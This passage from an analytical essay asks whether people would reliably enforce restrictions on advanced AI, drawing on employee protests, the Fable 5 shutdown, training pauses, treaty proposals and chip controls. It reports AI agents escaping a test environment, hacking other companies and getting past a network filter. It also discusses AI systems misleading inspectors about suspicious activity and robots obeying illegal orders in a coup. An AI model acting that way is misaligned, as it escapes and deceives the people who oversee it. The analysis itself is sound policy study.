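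Google later became less accommodating. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees over protests against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge it had made less than seven years earlier not to build AI for weapons.

In early 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. They urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

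The letter's title suggests that its signatories understood the weakness of the Maven protest, which was that the Pentagon loses little when one supplier refuses and another accepts. But less than 1% of the two companies' staff signed, a much smaller share than in 2018, and signing did not commit them to stop work.

### How OpenAI's staff overturned a decision by their board

In 2023 OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit board, which had a duty to put the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity ahead of investors' profits. The board's strongest power was to replace the chief executive. On Friday 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The dismissal was not itself a restriction on AI, because the board did not order anyone to stop or slow any work. But staff who can reverse a chief executive's dismissal could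 probably also defeat a restriction imposed by the same board.

By Monday more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The number eventually reached 738 out of about 770, or 96 per cent. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

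The staff had a strong financial reason to sign. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened the sale. An employee who hoped to sell $2 million of shares might have lost all of it if the company collapsed. Signing also carried little of the usual risk of defying an employer, because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI and said it would match their pay.

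Many employees were also loyal to Altman, and the board never gave them a detailed explanation of what he had done wrong. Tyler's research on legitimacy suggests that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the process was fair, and the board's process was sudden and secretive.

The 96 per cent figure probably overstates how strongly the staff felt. Some employees later told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign and that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft. Once most of a team has signed, the few who have not may look like supporters of the board, so some people may have signed because others had. Nobody knows how many would have left. The threat worked because the directors could not safely assume it was a bluff, and losing even half the staff would have left them in control of a company that could hardly operate.

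### Switching off Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of them, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned this to the Treasury secretary. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model.

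The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the chip cases, lacking the means to enforce a rule usually let forbidden goods through. Here it led to a broader restriction than the government had asked for, because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for giving foreigners access, and Anthropic faced none for cutting off Americans. Staff at Amazon's cloud business also had to act. The business said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's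 *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

Anthropic complied but said publicly that the order was a mistake. It argued that other companies' models could find the same software flaws, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe AI models, but through a fair and transparent legal process. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

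A company with doubts about an order's legality has much the same reason to obey as a soldier does. By obeying, Anthropic could contest the order later without risking prosecution, and it could switch the models back on if it won. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic had recent experience of the consequences of defiance, too. It had to go to court before a federal judge found the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

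Much less is public about the engineers who disabled the models. Herrera and Nolan describe calls between executives and officials, and technical staff who flew to Washington that weekend to negotiate, but not these engineers. No reports have emerged of anyone refusing. Shirking would have been hard to hide, since any customer could check whether Fable 5 still worked.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have had to help carry it out. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that it affected staff immediately, because many foreign-born employees needed the models for their work. Permanent residents were exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. An Anthropic spokesperson would not say whether foreign-born staff would lose access, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly the company applied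 the order internally. A breach there would also have been much harder to see.

Anthropic had given about 200 outside organisations early access to a related model called Mythos Preview, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some could still use it. The German technology site heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* suggests that the order probably did not cover this older version. If so, Anthropic was complying with the order's wording, although an official worried about hacking might have wanted it to do more.

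The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick said the company had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. The case is good evidence that a company can switch off a hosted model within hours, but weaker evidence about a long or permanent ban, because this one lasted only 18 days and everyone at Anthropic could hope it would end soon.

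### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted themselves in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

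OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would halt all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved "tool-use (defined broadly)".

There seems to be no detailed public account of how staff at either company carried out these pauses. It is unclear who stopped the runs, whether anyone objected, or whether anyone outside the companies checked that the computers were idle. No refusals have been reported, but this is only weak evidence that staff complied willingly, because an employee who quietly kept a small experiment going would have had no reason to announce it.

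One large training run is probably easy to stop, because it uses thousands of chips and managers would notice if it continued. Staff have more discretion in deciding which smaller experiments a pause covers. Under the September pause, for example, an engineer whose model looked up facts in a stored file would have had to decide whether that counted as using a tool. If he thought the pause was excessive, or had a deadline, he might have decided that it did not.

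Staff were also following their employer's instructions, and both companies expected to resume the work. The pauses therefore show little about how staff would respond if a government ordered a halt that their employer opposed.

### Signing "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

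Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted tools that would make it possible to slow AI development if that became necessary. This was a smaller request than a pause. They did not say when slowing down would be necessary or promise to stop work themselves, so an engineer could sign and continue training models without contradicting himself.

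Signing also carried little risk at some companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints a statement from OpenAI backing the effort. Signing reveals less about employees' own views when their boss has also signed than when their boss objects. The Maven protesters took more of a risk, and the dozen who resigned took a much larger one.

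A real slowdown would also cost many of these people money. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be billionaires or worth tens of millions of dollars. If an engineer owns $10 million of company shares and expects a long pause to cut their value by 30 per cent, supporting the pause would cost her $3 million, while signing the letter cost her nothing. Wealth may also make some people more independent, since an engineer who has already sold enough shares to retire can afford to refuse an order or resign. But in 2023 OpenAI's employees were expecting a large share sale, and nearly all of them sided with the chief executive who seemed most likely to protect it.

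The letter is still useful evidence about how staff might respond to an order to slow down. Given what they signed, most of the signatories seem less likely to see such an order as absurd or illegitimate, particularly if it came from a government process like the one they asked for. Each of them also knows from the letter that more than a thousand colleagues have similar worries. If people refuse only when they expect others to join them, that knowledge could matter more than the letter's wording. Proposed treaties to stop AI development would need many such people to cooperate.

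A conditional promise would be stronger evidence. If 300 engineers at one company pledged to stop work on a named model unless it passed a particular safety test, managers would have to plan for losing them, and outsiders could later check whether they had kept their word. The East Kilbride engineers made no such promise. Their motion of September 1973 only condemned the coup, and their employer did not learn what they would do until March 1974, when Fulton put down the card.

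## Whether this evidence applies to restrictions on AI

A sceptic can turn the cases so far into an argument against relying on people to restrict advanced AI:

1. People must at some point carry out any restriction on advanced AI.
2. People with orders of this kind have often refused or shirked.
3. The conditions that led them to do so will also exist for AI.
4. Therefore nobody can rely on human enforcers to restrict advanced AI.

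Whether the conclusion follows depends on how reliably a restriction must be enforced. A chip control that misses a tenth of smuggled chips may still slow a rival down. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, may have to work every time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single failure anywhere could kill everyone. If enforcement has a 98 per cent chance of preventing a breach in any one year, it has about a 67 per cent chance of preventing one for 20 years. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need about a 99.7 per cent chance each year.

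### How many people a restriction needs

The production of new AI chips depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that the process requires. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft of the proposal, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories produce all the main processors for these chips, but called the number speculative. Inspectors at the factory gates could record everything that leaves.

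Guarding a few factories around the clock would not take many inspectors. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people at one post at all times takes between eight and nine people working 40 hours each. Ten such posts at each of three factories would need about 250 people. A government could afford to pay, train and screen a force of that size well, although smugglers would have more reason to bribe each member of it.

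Chips already in use are harder to control. The proposed agreement would give countries 120 days to move every large cluster into monitored buildings. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 uses about as much electricity as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town and is hard to hide. Scher and his colleagues think investigators could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Searching for those would require police, informants and people to check sales records in every country that has chips.

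Delaying the restriction would give enforcers more to do, because better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, if 1,000 chips are enough to do something dangerous now, about 37 would be enough in three years. The proposal would therefore also ban much AI research, and inspectors would interview researchers to check that they had stopped. The leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Enforcement could require anywhere from a few hundred people at the factory gates to many thousands, depending on what the restriction covers and when it starts.

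### What the record leaves out

Refusals make news more often than routine obedience does. Suppose officials make a million enforcement decisions in a year and deliberately neglect their duty in 1 per cent of them. If journalists and historians describe 20 of the 10,000 failures and two of the 990,000 successes, about nine in ten of the published cases will be failures.

Studies of obedience cover very little of the work that inspectors carry out successfully, in arms control and elsewhere. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, countries have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified that most have been destroyed. In the United States, two government inspectors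 work permanently at every commercial nuclear power plant, and a slaughterhouse cannot operate unless inspectors are present.

However, shirking leaves even less of a record. The false pollution reports in Gujarat would have looked like another case of successful enforcement if engineers had not repeated the measurements. A record with no reported problems therefore supports neither side unless someone has rechecked the work.

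The sceptic is right that armies often refuse to attack crowds, although nearly half the armies in Croissant and colleagues' 40 cases obeyed. An order to attack a crowd is one of the hardest anyone can receive. Nobody has measured how often officers shirk when they check exports for AI chips, so the sceptic is guessing that enforcers often fail to carry out the orders that matter most.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

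Soldiers have most often refused orders when obeying meant shooting people they saw as their own. Someone who seals a server hall hurts nobody in front of them, so conscience will probably cause fewer refusals to enforce AI restrictions than it did to follow orders in Leipzig or Seoul.

An AI inspector cannot see the harm that a restriction prevents. A food inspector can see rats in a kitchen, but an AI inspector who blocks a training run has to believe that it might have led to disaster, and nobody will ever find out whether she was right. After ten years without a disaster, one inspector may conclude that the restriction works and another that it was never needed, and the evidence fits both conclusions. Even specialists disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform people at every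 task would turn out extremely badly. An agency that recruited from this field would hire many people who put the risk below 10 per cent.

The benefits that the restriction gives up are much easier to see. They might include new medicines and would certainly include a great deal of money. The market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to ban them in 1987. Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is about 30 times larger, which leaves far more money for lobbying ministers and bribing inspectors. Scher also cites Nvidia's $4 trillion valuation in August 2025, but the value of a company's shares is not comparable with the size of a market.

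Few enforcers could judge what they were inspecting, because it takes an expert to tell whether a program is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. The head of Amazon's AGI research lab has estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a leading model. Checking such work is easier than doing it, but the best checkers would still come from the profession that the restriction was closing down. They would know where a cheat might hide things, but they might also have friends, shares or hopes of a future job at the company they were inspecting.

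The sceptic's comparison with soldiers facing a crowd therefore fails, because AI enforcers have less reason to refuse on grounds of conscience. The comparison with customs officers who could not recognise the dismantled machines they were looking at is much stronger.

### Screening the people who guard nuclear weapons

The nearest precedent for choosing such enforcers carefully is the American military's Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the early 1960s. It covers people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Officials examine their background, health and record of drug and alcohol use before they start. Commanders and medical staff continue to monitor them afterwards, and colleagues must report worrying behaviour.

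The programme removes many people who have already passed its screening. In 1977 it covered 118,988 people and disqualified 4,973 of them, or 4.2 per cent, according to Defense Department figures. Drug abuse accounted for 1,365 of the removals, negligence for 828 and alcohol abuse for 256. Between 1975 and 1990 the rate was usually between 3 and 5 per cent a year. The rate is hard to interpret, because it rises both when people behave worse and when commanders look harder. At the 1977 rate, an AI inspectorate of 5,000 people would have to replace about 200 trained specialists every year.

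The military also has a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If 4 per cent of people were unreliable and the military paired people at random, only one pair in 625 would have two unreliable members.

This calculation assumes that people fail independently, but they often don't. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. Several people in turn skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads, and the bomber flew to Louisiana. No one noticed that the warheads were missing for about a day and a half. In 2014, the Air Force found that around 90 missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. They had all passed the screening, but they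 also shared commanders who expected near-perfect scores, and officers who think that everyone cheats are poor checks on each other.

Despite these lapses, there has never been an unauthorised nuclear explosion, and nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon. Part of the reason is that custody mostly requires people to leave something alone, so the warhead normally stays where it is even if a guard falls asleep. A sealed server hall has the same advantage, since the machines stay off unless somebody acts. A customs post doesn't, because the crate leaves if the officer does nothing.

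The nuclear record provides much less evidence about whether people would carry out a drastic order, because no American crew has received an order to use a nuclear weapon since 1945. The screening may also remove people for asking reasonable questions. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. A government that screened AI enforcers the same way would get people who follow even bad orders.

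### What a treaty would ask of people

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI companies are on course to build a superintelligence nobody can control. Their proposed agreement would start with the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.

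For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing before it could begin. They would check that the developers used only methods from an approved list. This resembles the two-person rule, with the advantage that the inspectors work for rival governments, so the American has a strong reason to look for cheating in Shanghai. But the Chinese government may pressure its own inspector there to sign, and if he always does, the arrangement is only as reliable as the American inspector.

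The proposal also provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. These inspections would need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres, so the treaty itself would allow obstruction from above. The two countries could still use satellites and spies to monitor each other.

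If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the agreement would authorise cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military action to destroy AI hardware. These measures could apply to countries that had never signed. Attackers would have to minimise harm to civilians where practical, explain their actions publicly and stop once the threat had gone.

When the proposal's supporters discuss whether people would do all this, they write mostly about leaders. Scher and colleagues expect that world leaders who understood the threat would probably accept limited military action. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly argues that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely help to enforce a treaty. In his talk, Scher said he hoped ordinary people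 would report their chips to the government because "they're usually law abiding. That's a claim." He also acknowledged that verifying a research ban looked hard.

A president who feared superintelligence would be less likely to hold back his own investigators, but a customs officer who had never heard of it would work no harder than before. If the public came to share the president's fear, as it does with nuclear war, many enforcers would too. According to the proposal, even the political will to adopt the agreement does not yet exist.

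Critics of such treaties doubt that the will to enforce them would last. Some point out that governments often announce firm limits and then retreat when enforcing them would have serious consequences, as strikes on a nuclear-armed country certainly would. Others compare AI with illegal drugs, which reach even prisoners under constant guard because the trade is so profitable. Defenders reply that weak enforcement can still delay the outcome a treaty is meant to prevent. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and did not test a bomb until 2006. But if an AI treaty must prevent every failure, a 21-year delay would be a success only if people used it to make AI safe.

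A cheat would also need reliable people, which the sceptical argument leaves out. A secret AI project would have to employ engineers, guards and electricians, and the proposed agreement would offer asylum to any of them who reported it. If a project had 200 staff, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 87 per cent.

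The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how wrong that estimate can be. The programme violated a treaty that took effect in 1975, and it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The staff lived under heavy surveillance, many knew only their own part of the work, and some believed the Americans were cheating too. An asylum offer helps only people who know they are breaking the treaty and can leave the country.

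### AI persuasion of enforcers

An AI system might also talk its enforcers out of doing their job. The best evidence on how persuasive current systems are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026 and since revised). Its four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system arguing for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

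The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. One group came from the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. Most of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
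|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they produced. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and message length, they did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

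In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results are weak evidence about how an inspector would act on duty. Participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and those who gave away their whole bonus lost £1. An inspector who approves a forbidden training run may lose her career or go to prison. She also has training, a rule to follow and a colleague who must agree, and she can end the conversation or check what she has heard. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from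 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

But an AI system would not need to make an inspector betray her country if it could convince her that an odd reading had an innocent explanation. That would work as well on a conscientious inspector as on a lazy one. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and an inspector who depends on the system to explain its own activity could struggle too. A second inspector adds little protection if both hear the same convincing explanation. An inspector might also talk to the system every working day, while each experiment measured the effect of a single conversation.

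An agency could reduce the risk of an AI persuading inspectors by keeping them away from the systems they inspect, or by allowing only short, slow answers. In the experiments, limiting the AI's answers this way left it about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, which is still more persuasive than most colleagues.

### Four orders

The conditions that matter differ a great deal from one AI restriction to another. The table compares four orders that a government might give.

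| Order | Who suffers in front of the enforcer | What failing to obey might gain him | When his superiors would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a crate of chips at customs | Nobody | An easier day, or a bribe | Perhaps never |
| Clear a data centre whose staff are sitting down in protest | Peaceful fellow citizens | A clear conscience | Within hours |
| Bomb a data centre abroad | Nobody he can see clearly | Safety, and a clear conscience | Within a day or so |
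| Stop a training run that would enrich his colleagues | Colleagues who lose money | Money and friendships | Within minutes for a large run, perhaps never for a small one |

The order about the crate seems the easiest to carry out but may be the least reliably followed. The officer decides alone, probably cannot recognise the chips and can ignore the crate without anyone noticing. He has no moral reason to refuse, but he may also have little moral reason to look carefully. The remedies are routine measures, such as better information about exporters, random rechecks and someone on call who can recognise a server.

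Police would probably clear the data centre, because they can break up a sit-in without shooting anyone. If 300 employees blocked the doors, 60 officers working in pairs and taking ten minutes to carry each person out would finish in 100 minutes. If 10,000 townspeople joined in, the same officers would need more than two days, and an impatient government might order them to use more force. The research on soldiers and crowds would then apply, and officers who had been willing to carry people might start to stall. The government could avoid the confrontation by cutting off the electricity from outside and stopping fuel deliveries for the backup generators.

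Aircrews would probably obey an order to bomb a data centre abroad, even though it is the most violent of the four. They are trained professionals acting at a distance against foreigners, and a strike needs few of them. When the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, seven bombers with two pilots each dropped the largest bombs, and no pilot is known to have refused. In 2003, 27 Israeli pilots publicly refused to take part in air strikes on Palestinian towns, but the air force had others and the strikes continued. More pilots might object to bombing a data centre in the middle of a city, with staff working at night, than to bombing a buried uranium plant. It is more doubtful whether a president would give the order at all if the country could strike back with nuclear weapons.

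The engineer who has to stop the training run has the most to lose, because a halt would cut the value of her company shares. But their value would fall whether she or a colleague stopped the run. The shares therefore give her a strong reason to oppose the order before the government issues it, and a much weaker one to disobey it alone afterwards. Anyone watching the electricity meter could see that the chips were still running. She would be more tempted to keep a small, hidden experiment going.

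Engineers at an AI company could threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But a government that wants training to stop has much less to fear from a walkout than a company's board does, because a walkout would also stop the training. The engineers could undermine the restriction more by taking jobs in a country that doesn't have one.

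## Whether machines could enforce more reliably

Governments could hand some of human enforcers' work to controls built into chips, software that monitors and raises alerts, and AI agents or weapons that act on their own, but all three leave some of it to people. For example, a customs officer who cannot recognise a smuggled server might do better if the server reported its own location.

| Substitute | What it does | What people still have to do |
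|---|---|---|
| Control built into a chip | Shows roughly where the chip is, or stops it running without permission | Install it, guard its secret keys, look for chips that stop responding |
| Monitoring software | Compares records or sensor readings and raises alerts | Install it, feed it honest data, investigate the alerts |
| AI agent or weapon | Decides and acts, for example by refusing a licence or guarding a building | Write its rules, choose when to use it, repair it, stop it if it goes wrong |

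### Location checks and locks

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. However, anyone who extracted the key could answer from a computer in Kuala Lumpur while the chip worked in Shanghai.

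Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and think governments could introduce it in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years and warns that the method is fairly imprecise. The method also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that does not respond may be broken, in storage or smuggled into China, and an inspector has to find out which. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use the check to decide where to send inspectors.

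Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that does something similar. It estimates a chip's location from network delays and hardware readings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The customer installs it, and Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who do not comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

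Congress may soon require chip tracking by law. In early December its leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Those warnings would go to the same government whose Commerce Department allegedly held back its own investigators in the Megaspeed case. Location records would not force anyone to act, but they would make inaction harder to explain.

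A stronger control would shut a chip down unless a licensing officer signed a new permit for it at set intervals, such as every 30 days. The chip would stop working if the officer did nothing, so laziness would no longer weaken the restriction. A corrupt officer could still sell his signature, and a superior who wanted to protect a company could still order an officer to sign, but either would leave a record.

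*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor, called a FlexHEG, that could apply many such rules inside the chip. If it resisted tampering well enough, governments would not need to know where the chip was. Existing chips are probably not secure enough, so the controls might require new ones.

Nvidia opposes any such lock. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too. The objection is serious because a thief with the regulator's signing key could license every smuggled chip, and an attacker who blocked the permits could shut down a hospital's servers. The Chip Security Act avoids the problem by not requiring a lock. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security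 Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. Without a required lock, people will still have to respond when a chip turns up in the wrong country, even if the bill passes.

### What machines do better

Machines do not get bored, take bribes or feel sorry for the people they inspect, and they can check far more than human inspectors can. *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), cites FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator, whose software monitors 600 billion transactions a day. Some government systems already act without waiting for a person. For example, the federal cybersecurity agency's software blocks more than a billion suspicious network connections a year.

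Software that only raises alerts still depends on the people who read them. If a daily location check covered 100,000 chips and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would produce 100 false alarms a day. BIS's agents, who already have more cases than they can handle, would have to choose which alarms to pursue.

Identical machines also make the same mistakes. Human inspectors who work independently can catch much of what their colleagues miss. A program that misses only 5 per cent of smuggled servers may do better than any one of those inspectors, but three copies of it will miss the same 5 per cent. A smuggler who finds out which servers it misses can send only those.

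Full enforcement can also make a law much harsher than the legislature intended. Suppose a paperwork offence carries a $100,000 fine and inspectors catch one offender in 100. Offenders then pay an average of $1,000 per offence. If software catches everyone, they pay $100,000 under the same law. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases. He adds that a president might claim a duty to enforce every law fully once machines made it possible. A legislature could lower the penalties, but it would have to do so before the software went into use.

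### Treaty-following AI

A state that signs a treaty cannot be sure its own officials will keep it, and its treaty partners know this. The state would be more credible if predictable AI agents ran its laboratories and data centres. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their principal's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. It calls this a self-executing commitment because the agents would keep the treaty without waiting for an official to enforce it.

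Under MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations, for example, an AI agent in charge of a data centre would refuse an order to start a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The other country in the treaty would mainly need to know that the agent followed the treaty, so it would have less need for full monitoring of the data centre, monitoring that could expose military or commercial secrets.

An official might then order four separate runs of 9 × 10²³ operations and combine the results. Each run is under the limit, so an agent that read the limit literally would allow all four, but an agent that considered the treaty's purpose would not. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses two ways to settle such questions. Agents could apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which take a treaty's purpose into account, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal.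 The article also argues that states should be legally responsible for what their agents do, so that a government could not blame a breach on its software.

The other side would have to verify that the agents follow the treaty, which is probably the hardest part. It would need to know that the model it tested is the one in use and that nobody has retrained it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable test exists for an AI system's future behaviour. Even with a perfect test, a government could give the forbidden work to human engineers or to an agent it had never declared.

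Treaty-following agents would therefore still need inspectors or controls in chips to back them up. If inspectors can see enough to do that, they could also look for forbidden training runs themselves. The best reason to use the agents as well is that testing one model could cover millions of its later decisions, including many too small or too fast for inspectors to notice.

### When one leader commands the machines

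People who refuse orders can weaken a good restriction, but they also make it harder for a leader to seize power illegally. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but a leader would not need their cooperation if AI systems loyal only to him did their work.

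In one of their scenarios, tension rises between two powers, and military officials hurry to buy robots that can replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the government bought the robots.

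In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that 10 per cent of an automated army could be enough for a coup if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Plotters usually win by convincing everyone that they have already won, and inactive forces help to give that impression. A rule that robots must stay inactive when the law is unclear could therefore help whichever side moves first.

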